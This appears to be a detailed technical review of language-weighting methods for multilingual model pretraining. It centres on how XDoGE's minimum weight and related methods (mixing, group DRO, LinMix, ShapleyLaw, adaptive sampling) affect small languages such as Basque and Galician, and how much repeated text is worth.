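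The order of the languages still changes with the proxy. Basque ranks first with the three smaller proxies and fourth with the largest. Galician ranks last with the smallest proxy and third with the largest. Only English has a nearly constant rank, with the lowest weight for three of the four proxies.

### How the minimum changed the result

Average weights across the four runs ranged from 5.8%, for Portuguese Wikipedia with the smallest proxy, to 12.2%, for Basque Wikipedia, so no source ended up near the 2% minimum. γ alone would have allowed one source to reach 78%. Since the minimum did not set the final shares, it must have changed the course of training.

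The projection does nothing in a step where every source is above 2%, and in those steps XDoGE and DoGE are the same algorithm. The minimum should thus matter most for proxies that would otherwise have starved many sources, and the weights fit this pattern:

| Proxy | Sources averaging below 2% without the minimum | Basque weight without the minimum | Basque weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1 | 24.5% | 21.9% |
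| 125M | 2 | 43.1% | 21.5% |
| 250M | 5 | 50.0% | 19.4% |
| 500M | 6 | 44.5% | 16.4% |

The projection could not have halved Basque's weight directly. It shrinks all sources above the minimum by the same factor, so the ratio of Basque Wikipedia's weight to English Wikipedia's, for example, stays the same. In the run with the 125-million-parameter proxy, raising two sources to the 2% minimum would have taken at most four percentage points from all the others combined.

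The rest of the change probably came through the proxy's training. A source held at 2% keeps contributing to the proxy's updates and, if the software samples by weight, keeps receiving a score. It also needs fewer steps to recover. A source whose weight grows 0.1% per step relative to the other sources takes about 1,500 steps to climb from 2% back to one-twelfth of the total, but about 3,500 from 0.28%, the average weight of Basque web text in the largest run. As other sources recover, Basque loses weight because the weights must add up to one.

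This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how often each source hit the minimum. The table also has only one run with the minimum and one without it at each proxy size, so some of the difference could be chance, though it is in the same direction in every comparison.

Lacunza and colleagues also report that the 125-million-parameter proxy had a clearly lower training loss with the minimum than without it. This is weak evidence of a better model, because training loss depends on the mixture of text as well as on how much the model has learned, and the two proxies trained on very different mixtures.

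### From twelve source weights to six language weights

To train the full-size model, Lacunza and colleagues add up the weights of each language's two sources and sample evenly from all of that language's text. They conclude that they can treat the learned weight as belonging to the language because its two sources ended up with similar weights. With this method, a developer can add a new collection without running the proxies again.

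This step removes the minimum for individual sources. Wikipedia makes up 1.4% of the English tokens, so with a language weight of 14.1%, English Wikipedia would get about 0.2% of the training samples, a tenth of the minimum that applied during the proxy run. Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedia would get about 0.15% each. Galician Wikipedia, which is nearly half of the Galician text, would get about 8%. The minimum that applies to the full-size model is 4% for each language.

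Lacunza and colleagues made two sets of final weights, each averaged over several proxies. The first set uses two 125-million-parameter proxies, trained from different random starts, and the 250- and 500-million-parameter proxies. The second leaves out the 500-million-parameter proxy. Neither includes the 70-million-parameter proxy, whose weights differed most from the others.

They took both sets from the last checkpoint of each run, and these weights can be further from uniform than the averages in the table. In one plotted run with a 125-million-parameter proxy, English finished at 20% and Galician at 13%, while the table's averages for that size are 14.4% and 15.9%. Galician's natural share is 0.04% by the paper's token counts, so its final weight in that run was more than 300 times its natural share.

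### More sources, more protection

A minimum for each source favours languages that have more sources. All six languages in this corpus have two, but large languages usually have more collections than small ones. If a developer added books, news and legal text in English, English would have five sources and a guaranteed minimum of 10%, while Galician's minimum would stay at 4%. English would also start with a third of the total weight, because the algorithm begins with equal weights for all sources.

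The number of sources is partly arbitrary. Splitting Galician Wikipedia in two would raise Galician's minimum from 4% to 6% without adding any text. Setting the minimum for each language and dividing it among the language's sources would solve this, but Lacunza and colleagues did not try it.

A minimum of 2% is impossible with more than 50 sources. For a corpus of 200 languages with two sources each, the minimum weight γ could be at most 0.25%, which would make all the weights equal. A minimum of 0.125% would leave the algorithm half of the total weight to distribute. A source at the minimum would then appear in only about 15% of 128-passage batches. To average 2.56 passages per batch from that source, as a 2% minimum does with batches of 128, the developer would need batches of 2,048.

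The scores would also take much more computation. Lacunza and colleagues list the number of sources as a limitation of DoGE, which computes a gradient for each one. Fan and colleagues reduce the computation in GRAPE by updating the weights only every 100 steps. They estimate the extra gradient computations for K sources at (K + 1)/100 of ordinary training, which is 13% for twelve sources and about 400% for 400.

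The minimum also does not depend on how much text a language has. In a run of 100 billion tokens, 4% is 4 billion tokens, or 19 passes over the Galician text in the six-language corpus. The 17.4% that the largest proxy assigned to Galician would mean 83 passes, slightly more than under equal weights. Lacunza and colleagues do not cap repeats. They evaluate checkpoints during the full-size run and look for a point where the model has seen enough text in the small languages without getting worse.

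### Mixing in a uniform share

DoReMi, the method of Xie and colleagues, guarantees a minimum through the small uniform share that it mixes in at every step. With k sources and a share of c, the rule is:

new weight = (1 − c) × weight + c/k

No weight can then fall below c/k. For the four sources in the first example, a guarantee of 2% takes c = 0.08.

| | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D |
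|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Projection, γ = 0.02 | 0.591 | 0.345 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Mixing, c = 0.08 | 0.572 | 0.342 | 0.061 | 0.025 |

Mixing raises every source that is below the average, including source C, which was already above the minimum. It needs only one pass and never changes the order of the sources.

The two methods differ more over a whole run. Suppose again that the weight of one of twelve sources grows by 0.1% per step relative to the other eleven. With no safeguard, that source has 99.95% of the weight after 10,000 steps. With a minimum of 2%, it reaches 78% after about 3,700 steps and stays there. With mixing at c = 0.001, the value Xie and colleagues used, it levels off at about 29%. At a weight w, the source gains about 0.001 × w(1 − w) per step and loses about 0.001 × (w − 1/12) to mixing. The gain and loss are equal when w² =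 1/12, which gives w ≈ 29%.

So mixing can restrain a slow drift better than a 2% minimum, even though it guarantees each source only 0.008%. Mixing acts on every step, while the projection acts only when a source has fallen below γ. The result depends on how fast the weights move. If the favoured source gained 10% per step, the same mixing would let it reach 99%. Xie and colleagues' weights on the Pile ranged from 0.18% to 60.6%. Raising c to 0.24, which guarantees each of twelve sources 2%, would hold the slowly drifting source at 8.4%, almost its starting weight.

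The comparison has a theoretical counterpart in online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions round by round. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analysed a learner that divides its weight among d options, sees the loss of each, and updates its weights by multiplication, as DoGE does. They measured regret, which is how much worse the learner does than a rival who may change its favourite option m times in T rounds. With a projection that keeps every weight at or above c/d, and a learning rate η,

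regret ≤ (ln d + m × ln(d/c)) / η + (η/8 + c) × T

A higher minimum lowers ln(d/c), the penalty for each change of favourite, because a neglected option's weight has less far to rise. It also raises c × T, the penalty for always keeping some weight on bad options. With twelve options (d = 12), ln(d/c) is 3.9 at c = 0.24 and 9.4 at c = 0.001. The proven bound for mixing is almost identical, and very slightly better.

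These guarantees cover the worst case, and two methods with equivalent guarantees can still behave differently in a given run, as they do with the drifting source. The theory also assumes that the losses lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the weights. In XDoGE, however, the weights change the proxy, which changes the scores. The bound explains why some minimum is useful, but it can't be used to choose the right value for six languages.

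### Protecting results instead of weights

A minimum weight guarantees that a language is included in training, but not that the model learns it. Another family of methods, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), targets learning more directly by minimising the loss on whichever group does worst.

DoReMi builds on group DRO, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. At every update, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss. The method has no minimum weight, but a neglected group should regain weight as its loss rises relative to the other groups' losses, provided the algorithm keeps measuring that loss.

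Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with drawing samples from every group equally often. One test was to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. The training set had about 206,000 sentence pairs in six groups, with only 1,521 in the smallest. For the other two tests, image models had to tell waterbirds from land birds and sort celebrities by hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each test in three ways and recorded its accuracy on its worst group:

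| Training method | Sentence pairs | Bird photographs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 64.8% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Equal sampling did almost as well as group DRO on the two image tasks but worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group, so the model learned that group at the expense of the others. XDoGE's weights are close to equal, so a model trained with them could have the same problem. But these tests fine-tuned classifiers, and a language model pretrained on billions of tokens may behave differently.

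They also found that group DRO can fail when the model memorises its training data. With standard settings, the models fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was no worst group to help. On the celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Stopping training early, or penalising large parameters more strongly, restored the benefit. The same problem could arise for a language whose text is repeated 80 times in training, because a low loss on memorised pages is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones.

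One of their remedies adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives more weight to small groups, which overfit more easily. On the bird photographs, it raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. If tokens are counted as examples, the added term would be about 40 times as large for Galician as for English.

The worst-case objective can be too strict when applied to languages. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three language pairs, where one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is lower, although nearly everybody would choose the first. In the paper's translation experiments, plain group DRO often improved results on the pairs with high losses but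 worsened them too much on other pairs.

Their solution limits how far the weights may move from the natural shares. If p is a pair's natural share and q its weight in the objective, the limit is

½ × (sum of p × (q/p − 1)² over all pairs) ≤ ρ

With equal shares and ρ = 0.1, the worst pair's weight can rise from a third to at most 54%. The first model then scores 0.64 and the second 1.0, so the first is better under this objective. This method beat the standard baselines on three sets of languages, both on average and for individual languages.

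A limit of this kind would still leave Galician with a small weight in the six-language corpus. With ρ = 0.1 and natural shares as the starting point, Galician's weight could rise from 0.04% to at most 0.9%. Reaching the 4% that XDoGE guarantees would take a ρ of about 2. A minimum weight could sensibly be used together with Zhou and colleagues' method, since it would protect the small languages while their method keeps the large ones from moving too far.

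In their experiments, scaling the gradients by the weights gave poor results, which they attribute to transformers, the standard type of language model, being sensitive to the learning rate. Changing how often training samples each language pair worked better. DoGE and XDoGE scale the gradients in the proxy, then change the sampling for the full-size model.

GRAPE can protect a language that has no text in the mixture by raising the weights of languages that help it. When Ukrainian and Romanian had high priority early in training, the algorithm increased the weights of Russian and Italian. A minimum weight can't protect a language this way, because it applies only to languages with text in the mixture.

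### When the minimum meets a repeat cap

Most recent methods for choosing weights cap each source but set no minimum, so a source can be dropped entirely. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) trains hundreds of small proxy models, each on a mixture where nearly every source is either at its cap or absent. It then uses linear regression to estimate how much each source helps, and fills the most helpful sources to their caps until the token budget runs out. To improve scores on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, it chose four of 24 web topics and dropped the other 20.

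Dropping sources makes sense when the only goal is a better score on a particular benchmark. If the sources were languages and the benchmark were in English, the same method could well drop Basque. A minimum weight prevents this regardless of the regression results.

Training many proxies on fixed mixtures also avoids the spiral that the minimum was meant to stop, because no proxy's weights change during its run. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) prefer this approach in *Olmix*, partly because earlier analysis suggested that the update rules of DoReMi and DoGE are suboptimal. Their method, developed for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of open models, uses three proxies for each source plus three more, or 39 for twelve sources and about 1,200 for 400.

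Their method also limits repetition. Baniecki and colleagues give the limit as four passes over any source. This cap can conflict with a minimum weight. In a run of 100 billion tokens, four passes over the Galician text supply 0.84% of the samples, but XDoGE guarantees 4%. Both limits can be met only in runs of up to 21 billion tokens, or about 160 billion with the 1.6 billion tokens of Galician in Lacunza and colleagues' later corpus.

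## Do the protected languages end up better served?

Lacunza and colleagues tested the XDoGE weights by training small models from scratch and by further training two pretrained models. In the further training, Basque benchmark scores rose by about a point and a half and Galician scores hardly changed. In the small models, Galician scores rose by up to a point and Basque scores mostly fell slightly. Chance could explain many of these small changes.

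They measured quality with IberoBench, a collection of more than 60 tasks for the Iberian languages, and added English tasks. They scored multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and open-ended tasks by overlap with a reference text. Every model got the same prompts with the same five worked examples.

### Small models trained from scratch

The small models had 250, 500 and 900 million parameters. At each size, Lacunza and colleagues trained one model with uniform weights, one with "four-proxy" XDoGE weights, and one with "three-proxy" XDoGE weights, which leave out the largest proxy.

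The uniform baseline gives Galician and Basque a sixth of the training samples each, about four times the 4% that XDoGE guarantees. Both mixtures therefore protect the small languages, and they repeat the Galician text hundreds of times (up to 450) over about 150,000 steps. The experiment compares learned weights with equal ones, but no small model was trained on the natural distribution, so it can't show whether either mixture serves Galician better than that distribution would.

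| Model size (parameters) | Average accuracy, uniform | Average accuracy, four-proxy | Basque, uniform | Basque, four-proxy | Galician, uniform | Galician, four-proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 39.55 | 40.50 | 36.75 | 36.87 | 32.64 | 33.65 |
| 500 million | 40.65 | 40.95 | 37.06 | 36.12 | 32.52 | 33.00 |
| 900 million | 39.99 | 39.60 | 37.07 | 36.47 | 31.05 | 32.10 |

The largest average gain, 0.95 points at 250 million parameters, comes entirely from Portuguese, which rose from 46.00 to 52.32. The average of the other five languages fell slightly, from 38.26 to 38.13.

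Galician improved at all three sizes, the most consistent result in the experiment. Extra weight is an unlikely cause, because Lacunza and colleagues describe Catalan and Basque as the highly weighted languages in this mixture, and Portuguese and Galician as the ones with lower weights. Basque got more weight and did worse at two of the three sizes. Even uniform weights would repeat the Basque text more than 200 times in a run of this length, so a higher weight may have added little except repetition.

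The scores also barely change with model size. Under uniform weights, the average was 39.55 with 250 million parameters and 39.99 with 900 million, and the largest model had the lowest Galician score. More than tripling the model's size raised the average by less than half a point, so a difference that small between two mixtures means little. Lacunza and colleagues acknowledge that models this small, trained on a limited number of tokens, could show only minimal signs of improvement.

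The perplexity results are less favourable. At 500 million parameters, average perplexity was 27.49 with uniform weights, 28.05 with the four-proxy weights and 27.87 with the three-proxy weights. Most of the increase under the four-proxy weights comes from Galician, whose perplexity rose from 29.38 to 32.07 even though its benchmark accuracy improved by half a point.

At 500 million parameters, Portuguese scored 53.19 with the four-proxy weights and 43.66 with the three-proxy weights, although the two mixtures are similar. An unstable Portuguese test seems to explain this gap better than a loss of transfer from related languages. Lacunza and colleagues suspect that Portuguese suffered because its relatives, Spanish and Galician, lost weight at the same time. But with the three-proxy weights, Spanish and Galician themselves scored slightly above the uniform baseline at 500 million parameters,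 and Portuguese scored almost three points above it at 250 million and 1.4 points below it at 900 million.

### Extra training for existing models

Continual pretraining starts from a model already trained on the languages, so it needs less text and less repetition. Lacunza and colleagues used two such models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center had pretrained Salamandra-2b (2.25 billion parameters) on 35 European languages and code. Lacunza and colleagues pretrained IberianLLM-7B (7.8 billion parameters) themselves on the six languages, code and three close relatives of the Iberian languages. They continued training for up to 80,000 steps with the FineWeb text in place of OSCAR, and used only the four-proxy weights.

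Salamandra-2b has a uniform-weight baseline and IberianLLM-7B has a natural-weight baseline, but neither has both. The table gives IberoBench scores.

| Language | Salamandra-2b, no extra training | Uniform weights | XDoGE weights | IberianLLM-7B, no extra training | Natural weights | XDoGE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.49 | 45.51 | 45.71 | 52.24 | 53.08 | 52.10 |
| Spanish | 50.19 | 50.14 | 50.85 | 46.75 | 48.70 | 50.46 |
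| Portuguese | 53.34 | 52.87 | 52.20 | 48.87 | 54.01 | 52.94 |
| Catalan | 51.66 | 51.78 | 52.69 | 53.76 | 53.40 | 54.77 |
| Basque | 38.47 | 39.35 | 39.97 | 39.76 | 41.03 | 41.44 |
| Galician | 29.54 | 29.66 | 29.74 | 34.31 | 34.64 | 34.28 |
| Average | 44.95 | 44.89 | 45.19 | 45.95 | 47.48 | 47.67 |

For Salamandra-2b, the XDoGE average is 0.30 points above uniform weights and 0.24 above no extra training. Lacunza and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level but don't name the test. For IberianLLM-7B, they report a significant gain over no extra training but not over natural weights, where the lead is 0.19 points.

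Basque improved by 1.50 points in Salamandra-2b and 1.68 points in IberianLLM-7B. Most of this gain would have happened without XDoGE, since Basque gained 0.88 points with uniform weights alone in Salamandra-2b and 1.27 points with natural weights alone in IberianLLM-7B. The learned weights added the remaining 0.62 and 0.41 points.

Galician gained 0.20 points in Salamandra-2b, but in IberianLLM-7B it scored 0.03 lower than with natural weights. Galician makes up about 0.3% of the tokens in the later corpus. XDoGE guaranteed it at least twelve times that share, with no measurable benefit.

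One possible reason is that Galician depends heavily on related languages. Spanish and Portuguese make up about 56% of the natural mixture but only about a third of the XDoGE mixture, so Galician may have lost as much from their smaller share as it gained from more of its own text. Lacunza and colleagues similarly say that the lower weights of Portuguese and Galician kept the two from reinforcing each other enough. Basque has no related languages, so it benefits more clearly from more Basque text.

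A parallel case is the tokenizer of the Salamandra models, whose vocabulary the developers built from an equal amount of text in each language, about 93 million words. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), this greatly reduced the number of tokens needed per word in low-resource languages such as Basque. Galician came out worse, however, because the equal shares cut Portuguese more sharply and the two languages share much of their vocabulary. Taking text away from a large language can therefore harm a smaller related one.

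### IberianLLM against Salamandra

Lacunza and colleagues also compared IberianLLM-7B with Salamandra-7B, a model of the same size trained on the 35 languages. IberianLLM was trained on three passes through a corpus with 0.53 trillion tokens of unique text, compared with 2.6 trillion for Salamandra. To keep English from dominating, they replaced the English OSCAR text with the smaller FineWeb-Edu, which brought the amount of English closer to the amount of Spanish.

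| Test | IberianLLM-7B | Salamandra-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Basque tasks | 37.36 | 39.87 |
| Galician tasks | 26.76 | 27.12 |
| Portuguese tasks | 58.80 | 63.78 |
| English tasks | 43.84 | 43.46 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 28.04 | 25.91 |
| Translation among Iberian languages | 23.63 | 25.42 |
| Translation involving other languages | 18.42 | 24.23 |

On Iberian tasks, IberianLLM reached 95.58% of Salamandra's average score with about a fifth of the unique text, which Lacunza and colleagues describe as 4.9 times greater token efficiency. It also translated to and from German and French at 76% of Salamandra's level, though its corpus presumably had no text in either language. Its lead on Belebele matters less than it seems, because guessing among the four answer choices would score about 25%.

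Salamandra did better in both Basque and Galician, so concentrating on fewer languages did not in itself serve the smallest ones better. The comparison also provides little evidence about XDoGE, whose weights were used only in the extra training.

### What the minimum weight contributed

The scores after extra training reflect the combined effects of new web text, more training steps, repetition, the learned weights and the minimum weight. The baselines separate only some of these effects.

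New web text and more training steps account for most of the improvement in IberianLLM-7B. Its average rose by 1.53 points with natural weights and by 1.72 with XDoGE weights, so about 90% of the gain needed no re-weighting. Portuguese, whose scores are unstable, makes up much of the natural-weight gain, and excluding it widens XDoGE's lead from 0.19 to 0.44 points. In Salamandra-2b, by contrast, training on new text with uniform weights slightly lowered the average. Lacunza and colleagues conclude from this that the new information can't be the only cause of the improvement and that the weights play the key role. That conclusion is reasonable for Salamandra-2b but less well supported for IberianLLM-7B.

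They think repetition also contributed to the gains, although the uniform run repeated text too. For most languages, scores in the uniform run fell markedly after 40,000 to 60,000 steps, while scores in the XDoGE run fell only slightly after 60,000 to 80,000. They regard this delay as an advantage of the learned weights, but it may just reflect a lower Galician weight and so fewer passes over the smallest collection. They do not say which step the scores in the table come from. If both runs were scored near the end, part of XDoGE's lead over uniform weights comes from the uniform run's decline.

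The effect of the minimum weight on the quality of a full-size model is untested, because Lacunza and colleagues trained no full-size model on the weights that the algorithm learned without a minimum. In full-size models, they compared the constrained weights only with uniform weights, natural weights and no further training. Since the constrained weights are close to uniform, these results could equally support a much simpler rule that gives each language an equal share and runs no proxies.

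### How Lacunza and colleagues defend the method

One of their three defences is that their models, with at most 7 billion parameters, are too small to develop the advanced abilities on which better data would show most clearly. They expect the conclusions to carry over to larger models, where training the proxy would take a negligible share of the compute. This is possible, but the from-scratch results don't suggest it, because the advantage of the four-proxy weights fell from 0.95 points to 0.30 and then to −0.39 as the models grew.

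Another defence of the weights is that they let developers steer a model toward chosen languages. If several proxies disagree, a developer can pick the weights that favour the languages that matter most. The extra training supports this, since Catalan and Basque, which had high weights, improved over both baselines, as did Spanish, which has close relatives in the mixture. In the small models, however, Catalan and Basque each did worse than the baseline at two of three sizes. Steering seems to work when the model has already learned the languages and the run does not have to repeat their text hundreds of times.

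The XDoGE paper also says that no set of weights is likely to improve every language at once, and that the original DoGE aimed only to improve more than half of its sources. XDoGE met that standard against uniform weights in Salamandra-2b, where five of six languages improved. Against natural weights in IberianLLM-7B, three improved and three got worse.

Two limitations that they acknowledge could explain why the weights did not do better. The learned weights do not account for repetition, because the proxy runs are so short. The proxies also start from scratch with uniform weights, even when the developer plans to use the learned weights on a model already trained on these languages. Starting the proxy from the weights used in pretraining might give a better mixture for further training, but they have not tried it.

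The timing of a change in language weights may matter as much as its size. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares a model trained on about 37% English at first and about 70% later with one trained on over 70% English from the start. The first model caught up on English benchmarks after the switch and kept its lead on multilingual ones. The developers credit the balanced early stage with aligning the languages, so that later English text helped all of them. But the later stage also cut the share of the noisy mC4 corpus from 64% to 16%, so data quality changed along with the language mix.

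### A test without repetition

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison of learned mixtures in *ShapleyLaw*. They trained models with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in ten languages, from English to Standard Malay. Malay had the least data available, at 12 billion tokens, which was enough to give every language an equal share of 10 billion without repeating any text.

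Their method predicts the loss on each language j from the mixture:

predicted loss = base loss × Θ_j^(−γ), where Θ_j = sum over languages i of (weight of i × transfer from i to j)

The base loss depends on model size and training budget, and γ sets how strongly the mixture matters. The transfer values range from just above 0 to 1, and the language that helps j most, normally j itself, gets a 1. To estimate these values, Cao and colleagues train a 50-million-parameter model on an even mixture and measure how much each language's gradients lower the loss on every other language. They then search for the language weights that give the lowest total predicted loss.

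The comparison models were trained on mixtures from four other learned methods (FamilyLaw, DML, ODM and ATLAS), uniform weights, temperature sampling with τ = 2, and two natural distributions. The loss is summed over all ten languages, and lower is better.

| Mixture | Summed loss | Weight of Malay | Languages at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 24.108 | 1.5% | French, Spanish, Malay |
| Uniform | 24.440 | 10.0% | none |
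| Temperature, τ = 2 | 24.683 | 2.4% | none |
| FamilyLaw | 24.749 | 10.7% | none |
| DML | 25.330 | 13.0% | English, Korean |
| ATLAS | 25.353 | 10.5% | English, German |
| Common Crawl shares | 25.491 | 0.1% | none |
| ODM | 25.544 | 1.5% | English, Korean, Finnish, Malay |
| FineWeb2 shares | 27.133 | 0.1% | none |

Four of the five learned mixtures did worse than uniform weights, with or without an adjustment for how hard each language is to predict. Moving from the natural distribution (the FineWeb2 shares) to uniform weights lowered the loss about eight times as much as moving from uniform weights to the best learned mixture, so a developer can get most of the benefit without an algorithm.

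The learned mixtures never give any language less than 1.5%, and several include weights of exactly 1.5%. The search therefore seems to have had a minimum weight, although Cao and colleagues do not describe one. They do mention that training became unstable when a language had 1.5 billion tokens or less, which is 1.5% of this budget. If there was a minimum, it did not prevent poor mixtures, since DML, ATLAS and ODM all gave English 1.5% and still performed worse than equal shares.

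The winning mixture gave Malay the lowest possible weight, so a low total loss does not mean that the smallest language did well. Cao and colleagues report only the total for this test, and gains in other languages could hide a rise in the Malay loss.

The ranking of mixtures also depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues optimised the mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian. The resulting mixture was 95.7% English, 4.0% Croatian and 0.1% each of French, Spanish and German. It had the best average accuracy, 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for uniform weights. The English-heavy natural mixtures scored almost as well, although they had done badly on loss.

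Within a single language, though, lower loss usually came with higher accuracy. When Cao and colleagues trained models on widely different mixtures, the loss on a language explained 86% to nearly 100% of the variation in its HellaSwag accuracy, and 99% for Croatian. Lacunza and colleagues found no such relationship for Galician, probably because their mixtures were too similar to produce distinguishable IberoBench scores.

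### Adaptive weights after pretraining

Weights that change along with the model may serve small languages better than the fixed weights XDoGE uses for full-size training. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues, 2026) tests changing weights during realignment, a stage after pretraining. In realignment, the model trains on English sentences paired with translations, learning to make its internal representations of each pair more similar and those of unrelated sentences less similar. The researchers then fine-tune the model on labelled English examples and test it in other languages without giving it labelled examples in them.

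Their main method treats the choice of language as a gamble between trying the most promising option and checking neglected ones. Every five steps, it gives each language a score:

score = average loss on the language + c × √(ln t / (n + 1))

Here t is the number of updates so far, n is the number of times training has sampled the language, and c is 0.1. A softmax function turns the scores into weights, which are always above zero. The second term acts a little like a minimum weight, because it grows when training rarely samples a language. After 3,200 updates, it adds 0.086 for a language sampled 10 times but only 0.009 for one sampled 1,000 times. A second version lacks this term and moves the weights by a small gradient step.

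Nguyen and colleagues tested XLM-R Large, a 560-million-parameter model, in 65 languages on three tasks: finding names, labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. The table groups languages by Joshi's resource classes, counting 0 to 2 as low, 3 and 4 as mid, and 5 as high.

| Language group | No realignment | Uniform sampling | Adaptive, with neglect term | Adaptive, gradient step |
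|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 75.86 | 75.03 | 75.02 | 75.14 |
| Mid-resource | 77.47 | 76.87 | 77.23 | 77.05 |
| Low-resource, in XLM-R's pretraining | 55.03 | 55.88 | 55.65 | 55.51 |
| Low-resource, not in its pretraining | 43.74 | 53.13 | 54.54 | 54.74 |

Adaptive sampling added about 1.5 points over uniform sampling for low-resource languages absent from XLM-R's pretraining data. For low-resource languages in that data, uniform sampling was slightly better, though the gap is within the variation between seeds. Basque and Galician belong to the mid-resource group under Joshi's classes. For that group, adaptive sampling reduced the damage from realignment but did not remove it.

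Across all languages, the method with the neglect term averaged 67.73, against 67.08 for uniform sampling, and it scored higher in 64.2% of the comparisons, each covering one task, language and seed. To test whether changing the weights during training mattered, Nguyen and colleagues learned a set of weights on a frozen model, then trained with those weights fixed. This did slightly worse than letting the weights change, which suggests that the best weights shift as the model learns, though they ran this test with only one seed.

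The method made less difference in other models. On Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 52.16 against 51.57 for uniform sampling, a gap well within the variation between seeds, and it scored higher in only 51% of the comparisons. (One of the paper's tables swaps the Gemma scores of the two adaptive methods, but the task-by-task results support 52.16.) A fixed set of 40 languages, chosen in advance for their diversity, scored 53.18, higher than either adaptive method. On four other models, the method with the neglect term ranged from 0.01 points below uniform sampling to 0.27 above it.

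## How much text does a language need before a larger share stops helping?

Giving a language a larger weight repeats its text more often in training but adds no new text. When Lacunza and colleagues weighted languages equally, their small models trained on the same 0.21 billion Galician tokens up to 450 times, and more than tripling the model's size brought no gain in Galician. Other teams have tried to estimate how much this repetition helps by using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on.

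### What a repeated page is worth

*ATLAS* has the broadest scaling law for multilingual training. Its runs cover models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages. The law predicts the loss on one language, the target:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D_eff^b

N is the number of parameters, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited model. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the runs. D_eff is the effective data, which combines the target's own text with text from other languages:

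D_eff = S(own text) + t₁ S(language 1) + t₂ S(language 2) + t₃ S(language 3) + t_other S(all other languages)

The three named languages are those that appear most often alongside the target in the training mixtures. Each t is a transfer weight, the value of a token in that language relative to a token in the target. The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U tokens of text and training reads D tokens of it, then

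S = D, when D is at most U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], when D is larger

The first reading counts in full, and each later one counts for less. S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however long training lasts.

*ATLAS* gives no fitted value for λ, so any worked example has to assume one. A λ of 0.1 roughly matches what Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 for models trained on a single body of English text. Four passes were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, further passes helped until about the sixteenth, and gains ended by about the fortieth. At λ = 0.1, four passes are worth 3.6 fresh ones under the formula, 16 are worth 8.8 and 40 are worth 10.8, and the limit is 11. The table applies the formula to Galician with this and two other values of λ.

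| Passes over the Galician text | Tokens read (billion) | Effective tokens, λ = 0.05 (billion) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 450 | 95 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With λ at 0.1, training on 95 billion tokens of repeated Galician text helps as much as training on 2.3 billion tokens of fresh Galician, and nearly all of that benefit comes from the first 40 passes. The loss falls even more slowly than the effective data grows. *ATLAS* fits an exponent b of 0.26 for Swahili, whose corpus has 0.77 billion tokens. With that exponent, 450 passes cut the data term of the loss by 46% compared with a single pass, whereas 450 times as much fresh text would have cut it by 80%.

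Adding new text helps far more than repeating the existing text. The later corpus of Lacunza and colleagues has 1.6 billion tokens of Galician. At λ = 0.1, two passes over it are equivalent to 3.1 billion tokens of unrepeated text, which is more than any number of passes over the original 0.21 billion tokens can provide.

### When repetition starts to hurt

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, because S never falls, but real models do get worse with enough repetition. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs at Apple with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Their main experiment limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with practically unlimited English. They report consistent results for French and Swahili.

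When German had a large weight, the loss on held-out German fell at first and then rose sharply. The number of passes through the German collection determined when the rise began, regardless of the collection's size or weight. A weight that was safe with one collection could therefore be harmful with a smaller one. With 50 million German tokens, the best weight was 9.5% for the smallest model but 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both weights come to about 20 passes.

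The best number of passes rose with the length of the run, reaching 15 to 20. Developers often treat four as the limit, and Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady supply of fresh English. Larger models began to overfit sooner than smaller ones, but reached a lower loss before that happened.

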